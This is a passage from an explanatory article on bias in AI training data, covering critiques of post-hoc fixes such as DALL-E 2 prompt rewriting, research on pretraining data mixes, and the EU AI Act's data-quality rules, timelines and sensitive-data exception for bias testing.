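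The paper criticises developers for correcting finished models instead of finding out why a problem arose. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model unchanged.

One objection is that people need protection from harmful outputs now and cannot wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but expect the same failures to recur if developers rely on those fixes alone. Post-training seems to leave stereotyped associations largely intact, which supports their case for studying earlier stages of training.

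Later work has only begun to answer the challenge. Yahia and colleagues' 25 training mixes show that data choices affect stereotypes, but the results are too inconsistent to provide a rule for choosing a mix. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge tracing methods by whether they improve decisions about pretraining data. It also cautions that the examples that have influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

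Until better predictions are possible, a developer can train several small models on each version of the data, each from a different random starting point, and compare the results. The repeated runs make it easier to tell a real improvement from chance, although the results may still differ for a larger model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to look for many of these faults. High-risk systems include those for hiring and credit scoring, and those in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

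Developers must examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in predictive policing. The article also covers developers' assumptions about what the data measure, so it should cover the assumption that cost represents medical need. It sets no numerical limits and names no method, so a developer could use the Data Bias Profile as evidence of compliance, but the profile alone could not prove it.

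These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 amendment, gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

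Developers need to know who belongs to each group to test a system by group, but EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The amendment also makes an exception, set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, for detecting and correcting bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

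The exception used to cover only developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, but it does not require these added groups to test for bias. A bank could therefore use ethnicity data to check a lending model it had bought, if it met all the conditions.
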